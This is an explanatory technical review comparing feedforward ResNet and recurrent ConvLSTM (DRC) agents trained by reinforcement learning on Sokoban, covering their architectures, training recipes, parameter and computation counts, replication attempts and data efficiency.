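# Feedforward ResNet and recurrent ConvLSTM agents compared on Sokoban

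## Sokoban, the two networks and how they learn

Researchers have studied whether a neural network plans better when it carries its computation forward from one move to the next than when it starts afresh at every move. They have mostly used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled board until every box is on a target square. Sokoban is a good test of planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable, sometimes many moves before the problem becomes obvious, so a player that reacts only to the current position tends to lose.

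The comparison is mainly between two kinds of network. One is a ResNet, a feedforward network that takes an image of the board, outputs a move and keeps no memory between moves. The other is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose internal state is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The DRC updates this state several times before each move and carries it over to the next. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained both networks on the same levels. Researchers had usually built learning systems that plan by giving them a model of their environment, supplied or learned, and a search procedure that tries out moves in that model. Guez and colleagues used neither. They identified planning by behaviour rather than mechanism, and expected a planner to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from comparatively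 little data and perform better when given more time to compute its moves.

Other groups have since studied the same networks. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, retrained the DRC and the ResNet and released the results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), a team centred on the University of Cambridge, looked for plans inside DRC agents and a ResNet of their own design. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) address the opening question most directly in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, where they trained one ConvLSTM-based design both with and without a state that carries over from move to move.

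### The puzzle

At each turn, the agent (the network playing the game) moves one square up, down, left or right. If there is a box in that square, the agent pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes.

They are enough to make mistakes permanent. Here is a toy level with a single box, where `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` the box and `.` the target:

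```
#####
#  .#
# $ #
#@  #
#####
```

The player can solve it in five moves, which are up, right, down, right, up. The first move right pushes the box against the right-hand wall, and the last move up pushes it onto the target. If the player instead walks round to the right of the box and pushes it against the left-hand wall, the puzzle becomes unsolvable. The target is in the right-hand column, and the player can't push the box back to the right because the wall occupies the square where they would need to stand. The position still looks solvable because the box can move up and down, but one more push in either direction puts it in a corner, where it cannot move at all.

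A player can learn to avoid corners by habit, but other traps depend on the layout of the whole level. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a web post about the Cambridge work, shows a level where the shortest route for one box runs right along a corridor and then up to a target. The agent would have to get below the box to push it up, but once the box is in the corridor, it blocks the way there. The first push breaks no local rule and is a mistake only because of where the agent will need to stand several moves later.

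The technical report *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) proves that Sokoban levels can emulate a computer with a finite tape. This places the general puzzle among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board. The result concerns boards of any size, but the levels in these experiments are small. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a conventional search program on them, and it found shortest solutions in a few seconds to 15 minutes per level.

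Almost all of those levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by computer and released. Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, so play happens on the 8 by 8 area inside. According to the collection's notes, *boxoban levels*, the levels come in three grades, unfiltered, medium and hard, and the unfiltered training set alone holds 900,000. The medium and hard levels are ones that earlier trained networks failed to solve. An agent fails a level if it doesn't finish within 120 steps.

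The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gets 10 more when all four boxes are on targets. Each step carries a small penalty to discourage unnecessary moves. A solved level is therefore worth 14 points minus the step penalties.

How much a step costs is less clear than it should be, and the three main studies differ in some other details of the game as well:

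| | The board as input | Cost per step | Step limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | 80 by 80 colour image, 8 by 8 pixels per square | 0.01 | 120 |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | 10 by 10 colour image, one pixel per square | 0.1 | random, 91 to 120 |
| Bush and colleagues | 8 by 8 grid, seven on-off values per square | 0.01 | random, 115 to 120 |

Taufeeque and colleagues otherwise followed the DeepMind set-up closely, but their results suggest that the penalty of 0.1 per step in the middle row is correct. They report an average score of −6.59 for a partly trained ResNet on medium levels. With a penalty of 0.01, a full 120 steps would take away only 1.2 points, so the average could not be that low. With a penalty of 0.1, they take away 12. A solution of 30 moves therefore loses 3 points out of 14 in their version, against 0.3 with the penalty printed in the other two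 papers. It is hard to say whether the DeepMind figure is a misprint. The difference matters somewhat for any behaviour that takes steps without touching a box, because under the higher penalty those steps must bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile.

### Learning from reward alone

Both networks learn by model-free reinforcement learning, in which they play Sokoban and training adjusts their weights using only the reward they collect. They are not given the rules, example solutions or a simulator for trying out moves, and neither has a separate component for predicting the next board.

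It has two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible move, and during training the agent draws its next move at random according to those probabilities. The value is a single number, an estimate of how many points the agent will still collect from here if it goes on playing as it does. "Points still to come" has an exact definition, the return

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'},$$

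where $R_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. The three studies in the table all set $\gamma$ to 0.97. At that rate the 10-point bonus for finishing is worth about 4 points when it lies 30 steps away and less than half a point when it lies 100 steps away. Guez and colleagues remark that this rather short-sighted setting slightly lowered the best performance they saw, and that they accepted the loss because it made training steadier.

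The two outputs correct one another, in an arrangement that the field calls actor-critic: the policy is the actor, the value estimate the critic. After a stretch of play the learning program compares what the agent obtained, $g_t$, with what the critic had predicted, $v$. It then shifts the weights of the network in the direction

$$(g_t - v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t).$$

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen move $a_t$ more probable, and the first sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. If the critic predicted 5 points for a stretch that was worth 7, the moves in it become more likely. They become less likely if it was worth only 3. Training also moves the critic's prediction towards the observed figure. In practice, $g_t$ includes real rewards for only a short run of moves and uses the critic's estimate for the rest. A small bonus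 for keeping the policy random prevents the agent from settling on one way of playing too early.

This takes a great deal of play, so the studies use IMPALA, a method that spreads the work over many machines or processes. Many copies of the agent (200 in the DeepMind study) play at the same time and send their games to a central learner, which adjusts the weights and sends them back. The learner's weights have usually changed slightly by the time a game arrives, so a correction named V-trace weights each move by how likely the current policy would have been to make it. In the FAR.AI version, 256 copies play 20 steps each between updates, so each update uses 5,120 steps, and the full training run of just over 2 billion steps has about 391,000 updates.

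Because of the 20-step figure, training traces how a reward depended on the recurrent network's internal state back through at most 20 moves, although the state itself can persist for a whole level. Training therefore never directly rewards the network for storing something in its state that is useful 50 moves later. Such habits have to arise through the critic or as a by-product of shorter-term ones.

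No term in the training objective rewards planning directly. If a network trained this way learns to work out sequences of moves in advance, it does so because that raised its score.

### The ResNet

Both networks consist mainly of convolutions. A convolution takes as input a stack of grids, called channels, with one number in each square. A 10 by 10 colour image of a level has three channels, for red, green and blue. Deeper layers typically have 32 or 64, and training determines what they represent. To compute one number of its output, a convolution takes a small window of squares, say 3 by 3, multiplies each number in that window in every channel by a weight, and adds up the products. It then moves the window by one square and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Each set of weights produces one output channel.

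This fits Sokoban well. A push works the same way everywhere on the board, and its result depends only on a few neighbouring squares, so a rule learned in one place holds in all others. However, information travels slowly. After one 3 by 3 convolution, the features at each square depend only on that square and its immediate neighbours, so information from one side of the board needs many convolutions to reach the other.

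Stacking convolutions is the obvious answer, with a simple non-linear function between them (here the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero), because without one the whole stack would collapse into a single larger convolution. Very deep stacks are difficult to train, however, and residual blocks are the standard remedy. A residual block adds its result to its own input:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x + \mathrm{conv}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)).$$

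The block then only has to learn a correction to its input, and it can learn to add roughly zero if it has nothing useful to contribute. This has some bearing on planning, since a series of small corrections to one running answer looks a lot like step-by-step refinement. Guez and colleagues grant that a deep feedforward network should in principle be able to carry out this kind of iterative procedure within a single move.

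The ResNet for Sokoban has nine sections. Each section has three convolutions, an ordinary one followed by two residual blocks of one convolution each. The first two sections have 32 channels and the rest have 64. In the DeepMind version, the first two sections also shrink the 80 by 80 image to 10 by 10, which leaves one position per square of the board. After the ninth section, the network flattens its output into a single row of numbers and passes it to a dense layer of 256 units, each connected to every number. The network computes the policy and the value from those units. The FAR.AI version has the same layout, with 4 by 4 windows throughout and no shrinking, because its input is already 10 by 10. It has more weights than the DRC it is compared with.

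The ResNet that Bush and colleagues examined is a different network, so results from one may not apply to the other. It has 24 residual blocks of two convolutions each, 32 channels throughout, and a rescaling step (layer normalisation) after every convolution. It too ends in a layer of 256 units.

### The ConvLSTM

The DRC is built from recurrent layers, which take their own earlier output as part of their input. The best-known recurrent layer is the LSTM, or long short-term memory. The DRC uses the ConvLSTM, a version of the LSTM that uses convolutions and stores its memory in stacks of grids instead of flat lists of numbers. In the Sokoban networks, these grids have the same height and width as the board. Each layer has two stacks of 32 grids, so it stores 32 numbers for every square in each stack.

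Those two are the cell state $c$, which is the memory proper, and the output $h$, which is what the rest of the network gets to read. Take the layer at depth $d$ in the stack, on its $n$-th update. It has three inputs: the encoded board $i_t$, the fresh output $h_{d-1}^{n}$ of the layer below, and its own previous output $h_d^{n-1}$. Write $z$ for these three laid on top of one another. The layer then computes

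$$
\begin{aligned}
F &= \sigma(W_F * z + b_F)\\
I &= \sigma(W_I * z + b_I)\\
O &= \sigma(W_O * z + b_O)\\
G &= \tanh(W_G * z + b_G)\\
c_d^{n} &= F \odot c_d^{n-1} + I \odot G\\
h_d^{n} &= O \odot \tanh(c_d^{n})
\end{aligned}
$$

The star stands for convolution, the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1.

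$F$, $I$ and $O$ are gates, with a separate value between 0 (shut) and 1 (open) for each square and channel. The forget gate $F$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $I$ sets how much of the new content $G$ is added, and the output gate $O$ sets how much of the memory the layer passes to other layers. Suppose one channel at one square holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the new content is −0.6 and the input gate is 0.5. The memory becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the output gate is 0.7, the layer passes on 0.7 × tanh(0.42), or about 0.28. Two more updates with the same values would make the memory negative.

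The gates do seem to help. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM with a recurrent convolution that had no gates, training became unstable and results varied widely between runs. A simpler layer with one gate and no separate cell state performed almost as well as the full ConvLSTM with half the weights, so the exact design is probably not critical as long as it includes some gating. The FAR.AI networks change one thing in the design, using $\tanh$ instead of $\sigma$ on the output gate, which allows that gate to flip the sign of the values it passes.

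### One move of the DRC

A DRC stacks $D$ ConvLSTM layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack $N$ times before each move. The notation DRC($D$,$N$) records both numbers. If $s$ denotes all the cell states and outputs of all the layers together, and $f$ one pass through the stack, then the state after move $t$ is

$$s_t = \underbrace{f(f(\dots f}_{N\ \text{times}}(s_{t-1}, i_t)\dots, i_t), i_t).$$

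This line contains two kinds of recurrence. The nested $f$s apply the same weights repeatedly to the same board within a move, and the $s_{t-1}$ at the centre is the state left from the previous move. Increasing $D$ adds weights to the network, while increasing $N$ only adds computation, so DRC(1,9) has exactly as many weights as DRC(1,1), which is an ordinary ConvLSTM layer with an encoder before it and an output stage after it.

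Most of the evidence concerns DRC(3,3). An encoder of two convolutions turns each new image of the board into $i_t$, a 10 by 10 grid with 32 channels (8 by 8 for the smaller boards of the Cambridge study). The encoder runs once per move, and its output goes to every layer on every pass, so each layer receives information about the board directly instead of only through the layers below it.

In each of the three passes, the bottom layer has no layer beneath it to supply input, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous pass instead. On the first pass of a move, this is the top layer's output at the end of the previous move. Guez and colleagues call this the top-down skip connection, and it lets the top layer's output influence the bottom layer on the next pass. The bottom layer updates its memory and sends its output to the middle layer, which does the same for the top layer.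 The second and third passes repeat these steps with the same weights and the same $i_t$, each starting from the memories the previous pass left. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore count nine layers of sequential computation per move, three layers times three passes.

Another connection, called pool-and-inject, gives every square a rough summary of the whole board. After each update, a layer takes the average and the maximum of each of its channels over the board, which gives 64 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into 32, and every square receives all 32 as extra input on the next pass. Without this connection, information would need many updates to cross the board, because each convolution covers only a 3 by 3 window.

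After the third pass, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded board, flattens the result, and feeds it to a dense layer of 256 units, as in the ResNet. The network then outputs the policy and the value, and the agent moves. The network's state carries over unchanged to the next image.

Guez and colleagues removed the DRC's two extras in turn. Without pool-and-inject, DRC(3,3) learned markedly more slowly at first but reached the same final level. Without the top-down connection, the results varied more between runs and ended slightly lower. Neither extra is essential, which makes it more plausible that the repeated, stateful core is responsible for most of what the DRC does.

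A tick is one pass through the stack of layers. An environment step is one observation and one move in the game, and for DRC(3,3) it contains three ticks. The studies also measure the length of training in environment steps. A thinking step is an environment step in which the network receives the same image again and runs its three ticks, but the experimenter prevents its move from affecting the board. Five thinking steps at the start of a level therefore give DRC(3,3) 15 extra ticks before its first move. Thinking steps would not help a ResNet, because it produces the same output each time it receives the same image.

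### Memory on a fully visible board

Designers usually give an agent a recurrent network when it can see only part of its surroundings and has to remember the rest. Sokoban is not like that. Every wall, box and target is in view at every step, and so is the agent itself. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same board, the possibilities from there on are identical, so a best move exists for each board regardless of how the agent got there. A giant table that listed every board with its best move would play as well as anything with a memory could. (The step limit spoils this slightly. The board carries no clock, and an agent that knew it had four steps left might do best to push one more box onto a target and give up on the rest. That can only matter near the end of an attempt.)

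Apart from the clock, the board shows every fact about the position, so a DRC's state can help mainly by preserving earlier computation. The difficulty in Sokoban is working out what the visible facts imply, and most moves change those facts very little. When the agent takes a step without pushing a box, only its own position changes, and the rest of a sound plan still works. A ResNet nevertheless has to compute its next move from scratch, while the DRC can continue from where its last tick ended. The median solution for the unfiltered training levels is 30 moves long, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. Over such a level, a ResNet carries out 30 separate computations, and DRC(3,3) carries out a single chain of 90 ticks.

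Anokhin and colleagues point out that the longer chain helps when successive steps belong to the same problem, especially when easy moves come before a hard one. For example, an agent walking down a corridor can refine its plan on the way. If every step posed a new, unrelated problem, the earlier computation would be useless. Sokoban clearly suits the longer chain, but the benefit is not guaranteed. The hardest decision in a level may well be the first push, and if a box stands next to the agent at the start, the agent has few steps to build up computation before making it.

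A feedforward network could in principle be deep enough to compute everything it needs within one move. Guez and colleagues say that such a network might "perhaps match" their recurrent ones. It would have to repeat all the computation at every move, since a ResNet has no memory to store the result.

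## How evenly the two networks were matched

If a DRC plays Sokoban better than a ResNet, its memory is only one possible reason. It might also have more weights, do more computation for each move, train for longer, or train under settings that suit it better. The three main studies differ on all of these:

| | Guez and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
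| Main networks | DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1), ResNet with 9 sections | the same three | DRC(3,3), ResNet with 24 blocks |
| Environment steps | 1 to 2 billion | 2.003 billion | 250 million |
| Training runs | 5 per network | 5 per network | one main agent of each kind |
| Basis for the settings | tuned on the DRC | tuned on the ResNet and DRC(3,3) together | mostly DeepMind's |
| Steps per weight update | 640 | 5,120 | 320 |

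### Training and tuning

Guez and colleagues tuned their training settings on the DRC, including the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. For the ResNet, they tried several architectures and kept the one that performed best, but the search they describe did not include the learning rate. For another competitor, a network with a planning procedure built into its structure, they tried 102 combinations of settings, including the learning rate. The ResNet might have performed better with settings tuned for it instead of for the DRC.

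The FAR.AI study is fairer on this point. Taufeeque and colleagues tuned one set of settings on a combination of the ResNet and DRC(3,3), then trained five copies of each network from different random starting points for about 2 billion steps. The resulting settings are almost exactly DeepMind's. DeepMind's settings may have suited the ResNet well enough all along, or the FAR.AI search may have started from them and not gone far. Neither study describes tuning settings for the ResNet alone, so it might still have some room to improve.

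The two recipes differ in $\lambda$, a setting from 0 to 1 that determines how much the training target relies on rewards the agent collected rather than on the critic's estimate. It is 0.97 in the DeepMind and Cambridge studies and 0.5 in FAR.AI's. Each FAR.AI update also uses eight times as many steps as DeepMind's, so the same amount of play produces an eighth as many updates.

The Cambridge agents' step count of 250 million understates their training. At 320 steps per update, they had about 780,000 updates, twice as many as the FAR.AI agents, from an eighth as many steps. Bush and colleagues trained their ResNet the same way as their DRC. They wanted to know whether a generic feedforward network forms plans at all, and they call their evidence on this preliminary. Their ResNet's performance is therefore weak evidence of how well a ResNet can play.

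### Counting the weights

The DeepMind paper lists 52,584,982 parameters (weights, plus the constants that layers add to their results) for the Sokoban ResNet and 2,042,376 for DRC(3,3). By those figures, the recurrent network outperformed a ResNet about 26 times its size. FAR.AI's ResNet has 3,068,421 parameters and its DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125. Taufeeque and colleagues asked the DeepMind authors about the discrepancy and learned that the FAR.AI architecture is comparable in size to the original and that some of the published numbers are typographical errors.

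Readers can check the FAR.AI parameter totals against the layers. A convolution with a 4 × 4 kernel and 64 input and 64 output channels has 4 × 4 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 weights and 64 biases, for a total of 65,600 parameters. The ResNet has 27 convolutions, 20 of them this size.

Each ConvLSTM layer has 148,800 parameters. It takes in 128 channels, 32 each from the encoded board, the neighbouring layer, its own previous output and the pooled summary of the board, and outputs 128, 32 each for $F$, $I$, $O$ and $G$. With 3 by 3 windows, this requires 147,456 weights. A further input channel marks the edge of the board and adds 1,152. The remaining parameters are 128 biases and 64 pooling weights, since the FAR.AI version combines only each channel's own average and maximum.

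The whole count, worked out in this way, is:

| | ResNet | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | none | 17,984 |
| Main body | 1,428,480 | 3 × 148,800 = 446,400 |
| Dense layer of 256 units | 1,638,656 | 819,456 |
| Policy and value outputs | 1,285 | 1,285 |
| Total | 3,068,421 | 1,285,125 |

Both columns add up exactly to the totals that Taufeeque and colleagues report.

The figure of 52.6 million, which neither paper explains, probably comes from applying a different ResNet to Sokoban images. Guez and colleagues used that network for MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man game. It has three small convolutions followed by eight residual blocks, and it never shrinks its input. On an 80 by 80 Sokoban image, its dense layer would receive 80 × 80 × 32 = 204,800 numbers, and connecting those to 256 units takes 52.4 million weights. With the convolutions and outputs included, the total is 52,584,982,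 exactly the number in the table. The same calculation for MiniPacman's 15 by 19 board gives 2,490,902, which also exactly matches the table's entry for that game.

So the published figure is almost certainly for a different ResNet from the one the paper describes for Sokoban. The figure may be left over from the search for the best architecture. The ResNet described would have about 3.2 million parameters, slightly more than the FAR.AI version, because its first section uses larger windows.

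The DRC's printed figure of 2.04 million may be correct. If DeepMind's dense layer took the top layer's output concatenated with the encoded board, as the Cambridge one does, it would need 819,200 more weights than the FAR.AI version. That would bring the total to 2.10 million, which is close to the printed figure but doesn't match it, so this explanation is only a guess.

With the corrected figures, the ResNet in the FAR.AI version still has 2.4 times as many parameters as the ConvLSTM, or about three times as many if the dense layers and outputs are excluded. A shortage of parameters therefore cannot explain why the ResNet performs worse, although the difference in size is much smaller than it appeared in the DeepMind table.

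### Computation for each move

Parameter counts are a poor measure of how much computation each network does, because the DRC applies the same weights repeatedly. The estimates below are calculated from the layer sizes, not taken from the papers. They count multiply-adds, in which a network multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a running sum.

On a 10 by 10 grid, a convolution uses each weight once per square, or 100 times. The ResNet's convolutions therefore need about 143 million multiply-adds. Its dense layer uses each weight only once and adds 1.6 million, for a total of about 144 million per move.

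DRC(3,3) has less than a third as many weights in its main body, but it runs them three times:

$$446{,}400 \times 100 \times 3 \approx 134 \text{ million}.$$

The encoder and the dense layer bring the total to about 136 million. The two FAR.AI networks therefore do nearly the same amount of computation per move, with the ResNet doing about 6% more.

This close match depends on window size. The ResNet's 4 by 4 window has 16 positions, while the ConvLSTM's 3 by 3 window has 9. With 3 by 3 windows throughout, the same ResNet would need about 82 million multiply-adds. In the DeepMind version, the ResNet needs more multiply-adds than the DRC, about 196 million compared with 139 million, because the ResNet's first section applies 8 by 8 windows to a 20 by 20 grid.

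In the Cambridge study, the imbalance is probably reversed, with the ResNet doing less computation than the DRC. If the 24-block ResNet has 3 by 3 windows, like the DRC in the same study, it needs about 29 million multiply-adds per move on the 8 by 8 board, compared with about 86 million for DRC(3,3). That difference alone could explain a weaker plan in the ResNet.

DRC(1,1) has 987,525 parameters, not far below DRC(3,3), but it needs only about 17 million multiply-adds per move, an eighth as many as DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues put the difference at around three times, so they may have meant something else, such as running time. Taufeeque and colleagues say DRC(1,1) plays worse than the ResNet because it has fewer parameters, but DRC(3,3) also has far fewer parameters than the ResNet and plays better, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation. DRC(1,1)'s small amount of computation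 is at least as plausible a cause.

All these figures cover a single move. A DRC also starts each move with the state carried over from earlier moves, and per-move counts don't measure how much this helps.

### What remains different

The two FAR.AI networks use similar amounts of computation, have similar settings and were trained equally long, but the ResNet has more parameters. They also differ in several ways besides the ConvLSTM's memory.

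The DRC shares its weights across ticks, so whatever a layer learns to do on one tick, it also does on every later tick and move. The ResNet has separate weights in each of its 27 convolutions, so if it needs the same operation at several depths, it must learn it separately at each one. This alone could make the two networks learn at different speeds, even if the DRC kept no state between moves.

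The ConvLSTM layers also have gates, which multiply one computed quantity by another, so one part of the computation can switch another part on or off. The ResNet adds the outputs of its convolutions and replaces negative numbers with zero, so it has no direct way to do this.

Pool-and-inject also lets information cross the board faster in the DRC. The ResNet's disadvantage is reduced by its 27 convolutions with 4 by 4 windows, which together reach across a 10 by 10 board several times over.

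The DRC receives the encoded board at every layer on every tick, so its layers can use their channels for other things without losing information about the walls and boxes. The ResNet receives the board only once, at its first layer. Its residual connections can carry that information to later layers, but it has to share channels with everything else the network computes. The DRC also has a small addition that the ResNet lacks, a marker for the edge of the board.

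Comparing the two complete networks cannot separate the effect of any of these differences from the effect of carrying a state between moves. Separating them requires experiments that change one component at a time.

### Have other groups obtained the same results?

Taufeeque and colleagues extracted the learning curves from the PDF of DeepMind's paper and plotted their own over them. The curves for the two networks that matter most, DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, are compatible with the originals. This makes it unlikely that the gap between the two networks came from a peculiarity of DeepMind's software or from tuning on the DRC alone.

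However, they could not reproduce the curve for DRC(1,1). They also found their implementation much less stable than DeepMind's, with large swings during training, and left the problem for later work. Any argument about how DRC(1,1) ranks against the ResNet therefore depends on which implementation of DRC(1,1) it uses.

An earlier attempt to replicate the DRC went worse. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger's *Thinker* (2023) presents an agent that learns a model of its environment and how to search in it, and compares this agent with the DRC and other competitors. It plots two DRC curves, one copied from DeepMind and one from its own replication. Taufeeque and colleagues call that replication decent, but considerably slower to learn and lower at its peak. Early in training, after 20 million steps, the DeepMind curve is at 80% of levels solved, while *Thinker* reports at most 21% for the other competitors,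 which include the replication.

Two of those three authors later worked on the Cambridge study, whose DRC(3,3) reached 97.3% on unfiltered test levels, so the architecture was probably not the cause. Small details of training seem to matter a lot. For instance, Taufeeque and colleagues warn against the common practice of rescaling the differences between obtained and predicted points, $g_t - v$, to a standard size before each update. The groups are not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-wrote both the FAR.AI and the Cambridge papers.

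The rules of the game may also have differed slightly between papers. The penalty per step is 0.01 or 0.1 depending on the paper, and the DeepMind and Cambridge agents can stand still, while FAR.AI's must always attempt a move. Within each study both networks play by the same rules, so these differences give neither an obvious advantage. Both must often walk around a box before pushing it, but only a network with memory can gain computing time by standing still or walking in a circle, so a higher penalty might hurt the DRC slightly more.

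FAR.AI's curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet agree with DeepMind's, which is a little surprising if the penalties really differed by a factor of ten. Either the penalty has little effect on how many levels an agent solves, or the penalty value in DeepMind's paper is a misprint. In both cases, success rates are safer to compare across the studies than average scores, which include the penalty.

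## How fast each network learns

"Data efficiency" can mean that a network needs few environment steps to reach a given success rate, or that it needs few distinct levels to learn something that also works on levels it has never played. A network can be efficient in only one of these senses. For example, an agent that replays the same 1,000 levels for a billion steps uses few levels but many environment steps. Guez and colleagues measured both kinds of efficiency, but they compared the DRC with the ResNet only on environment steps.

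### Environment steps

The DeepMind networks trained on the unfiltered levels and solved the following shares of unfiltered test levels, which they had never played:

| | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |

At 20 million steps, the DRC already plays well, while the ResNet can hardly play. The gap between them is 66 percentage points at that stage and shrinks to 3 by a billion steps.

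The plain network is essentially the ResNet with its residual blocks removed. It has nine convolutions, one for each of the ResNet's nine sections, and its printed parameter count of 2,089,222 matches that layout. The ResNet's 18 extra convolutions therefore slowed its start (14% against the plain network's 25%) but halved its final failures from 8% to 4%. Some of the slow start may also come from a learning rate that did not suit the ResNet. A deeper feedforward network can evidently learn to play better, but the extra layers help only after a lot of play. DRC(3,3) started faster than both.

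The ResNet is still highly competitive. Guez and colleagues also trained three networks with built-in planning procedures, and these solved 84%, 57% and 56% of the test levels after a billion steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues give results at four points in training, to one decimal place. The last three columns below follow from theirs:

| Environment steps | ResNet solved | DRC(3,3) solved | ResNet failed | DRC(3,3) failed | ResNet failures per DRC failure |
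|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 12.2% | 4.6% | 2.7 |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 6.9% | 2.1% | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 5.8 |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0 |

The DRC solves 95.4% of levels after 100 million steps, while the ResNet needs a billion steps to reach the same rate, about ten times as many. To reach 97.9%, the DRC needs 500 million steps and the ResNet needs 2 billion, about four times as many.

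The failure columns show differences that are hard to see in success rates near 100%. At a billion steps, 99.2% and 95.4% both look good, but one network fails 8 levels in 1,000 and the other fails 46. Early in training, however, failure ratios can understate differences. At 20 million steps in the DeepMind study, the DRC failed 20% of levels, so no network could have failed more than five times as often, and the ratio of 4.3 makes the ResNet look closer to the DRC than it was. The DeepMind figures at a billion steps also give a ratio of four, but they are rounded to whole percentages, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to nine.

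The tenfold figure is rough too. The FAR.AI table reports one selected training run of each network on 1,000 test levels, so chance could easily move a result by half a point or more. Because the ResNet gained only 2.3 points between 500 million and a billion steps, lowering or raising its target by one point would change the ratio to about eight or fourteen, using linear interpolation between the measurements.

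The learning-rate schedule probably helps the ResNet in this calculation. Both networks' learning rates fell steadily over the 2 billion steps to a hundredth of their starting value, and lowering the rate usually improves results. The DRC reached 97.9% when its rate was still about three quarters of the starting value, whereas the ResNet reached that score at the end, when its rate was lowest. A DRC run planned to finish at 500 million steps might have scored higher than 97.9%, in which case the ResNet would need more than four times as many steps to match it.

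The two FAR.AI networks do nearly the same amount of computation per move, so ten times as many steps takes about ten times the computation. Training hours don't scale the same way, because the hardware can process a ResNet's 20 moves in parallel during training but must process a DRC's moves in order, since each depends on the state left by the previous one.

The DRC learns faster, but the ResNet scores slightly higher at the same success rate. When both networks solve 95.4% of levels, the ResNet's average score is 9.75 and the DRC's is 9.58. At 97.9%, the scores are 10.29 and 10.21. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, these differences equal one or two steps per level. The ResNet may take slightly shorter routes, or it may get more boxes onto targets in the levels it fails. Either could be because it had trained much longer by the time it reached the same success rate.

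The ResNet may still have been improving at 2 billion steps. Its failure rate on unfiltered levels more than halved over the second billion, while the DRC's went from 8 in 1,000 to 7. The evidence from these levels that the DRC learns faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can reach a higher final success rate. However, few unfiltered levels are difficult, and the gap between the fully trained networks is far larger on the medium-difficulty levels.

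### A newer comparison with and without memory

Anokhin and colleagues trained for only 50 million steps and tested on the same 1,000 unfiltered levels as the FAR.AI study. Their version without memory is not a ResNet. It is a stack of the same ConvLSTM layers, with the cell states fixed at zero and nothing carried from one move to the next. They tried many layouts at three budgets for computation per move. The best test results at each budget, averaged over three training runs, were:

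| Computation per move | State carried over | No state carried over | Failures without state per failure with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92.7% | 74.6% | 3.5 |
| Medium | 96.7% | 86.7% | 4.0 |
| Large | 98.7% | 93.0% | 5.4 |

The failure ratios are close to those for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, even though the network's design is quite different. Neither version runs the same layers several times within a move, so repeated passes can't explain the difference.

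After the same amount of play, the recurrent network on the small budget solved about the same share of levels as the memoryless network on the large budget. Both used layers built from blocks of the same width, with 4 blocks in the recurrent network and 208 in the memoryless one. The memoryless network therefore needed roughly fifty times as much computation per move to match the recurrent one.

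After only 50 million steps, though, it is hard to tell whether a network is learning slowly or will never do better. An older result suggests that slow learning is at least part of the explanation. To produce the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset at every step, so it had no memory between moves. It solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels, close to the ResNet's final result. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the DRC(1,1) may have trained for far longer than 50 million steps, and its encoder and output stage differ from those in the newer study. Still, a network evidently doesn't need memory to solve most of these levels eventually.

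Step counts are safer to compare within a study than between studies. The best recurrent network of Anokhin and colleagues solved 98.7% of levels after 50 million steps, while FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) needed between 500 million and a billion to reach that level. Much of this difference probably comes from the training recipe and the larger size of the newer network. Anokhin and colleagues update the weights every 640 steps and FAR.AI every 5,120, so 50 million steps produce about 78,000 updates in the first study and fewer than 10,000 in the second. The learning algorithm also matters. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a web summary of the FAR.AI work, reports that preliminary runs with PPO, another common actor-critic method, solved substantially fewer levels than runs with IMPALA.

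### Distinct levels

To find out how many different levels a network needs, Guez and colleagues trained DRCs on all 900,000 unfiltered training levels, on 10,000 of them, and on 1,000. An attempt lasts at most 120 steps, so a billion steps contain at least 8.3 million attempts. That is about nine per level with 900,000 levels, more than 800 with 10,000, and more than 8,000 with 1,000. With so much repetition on the smaller sets, a network might learn what to do on particular boards instead of learning to play Sokoban.

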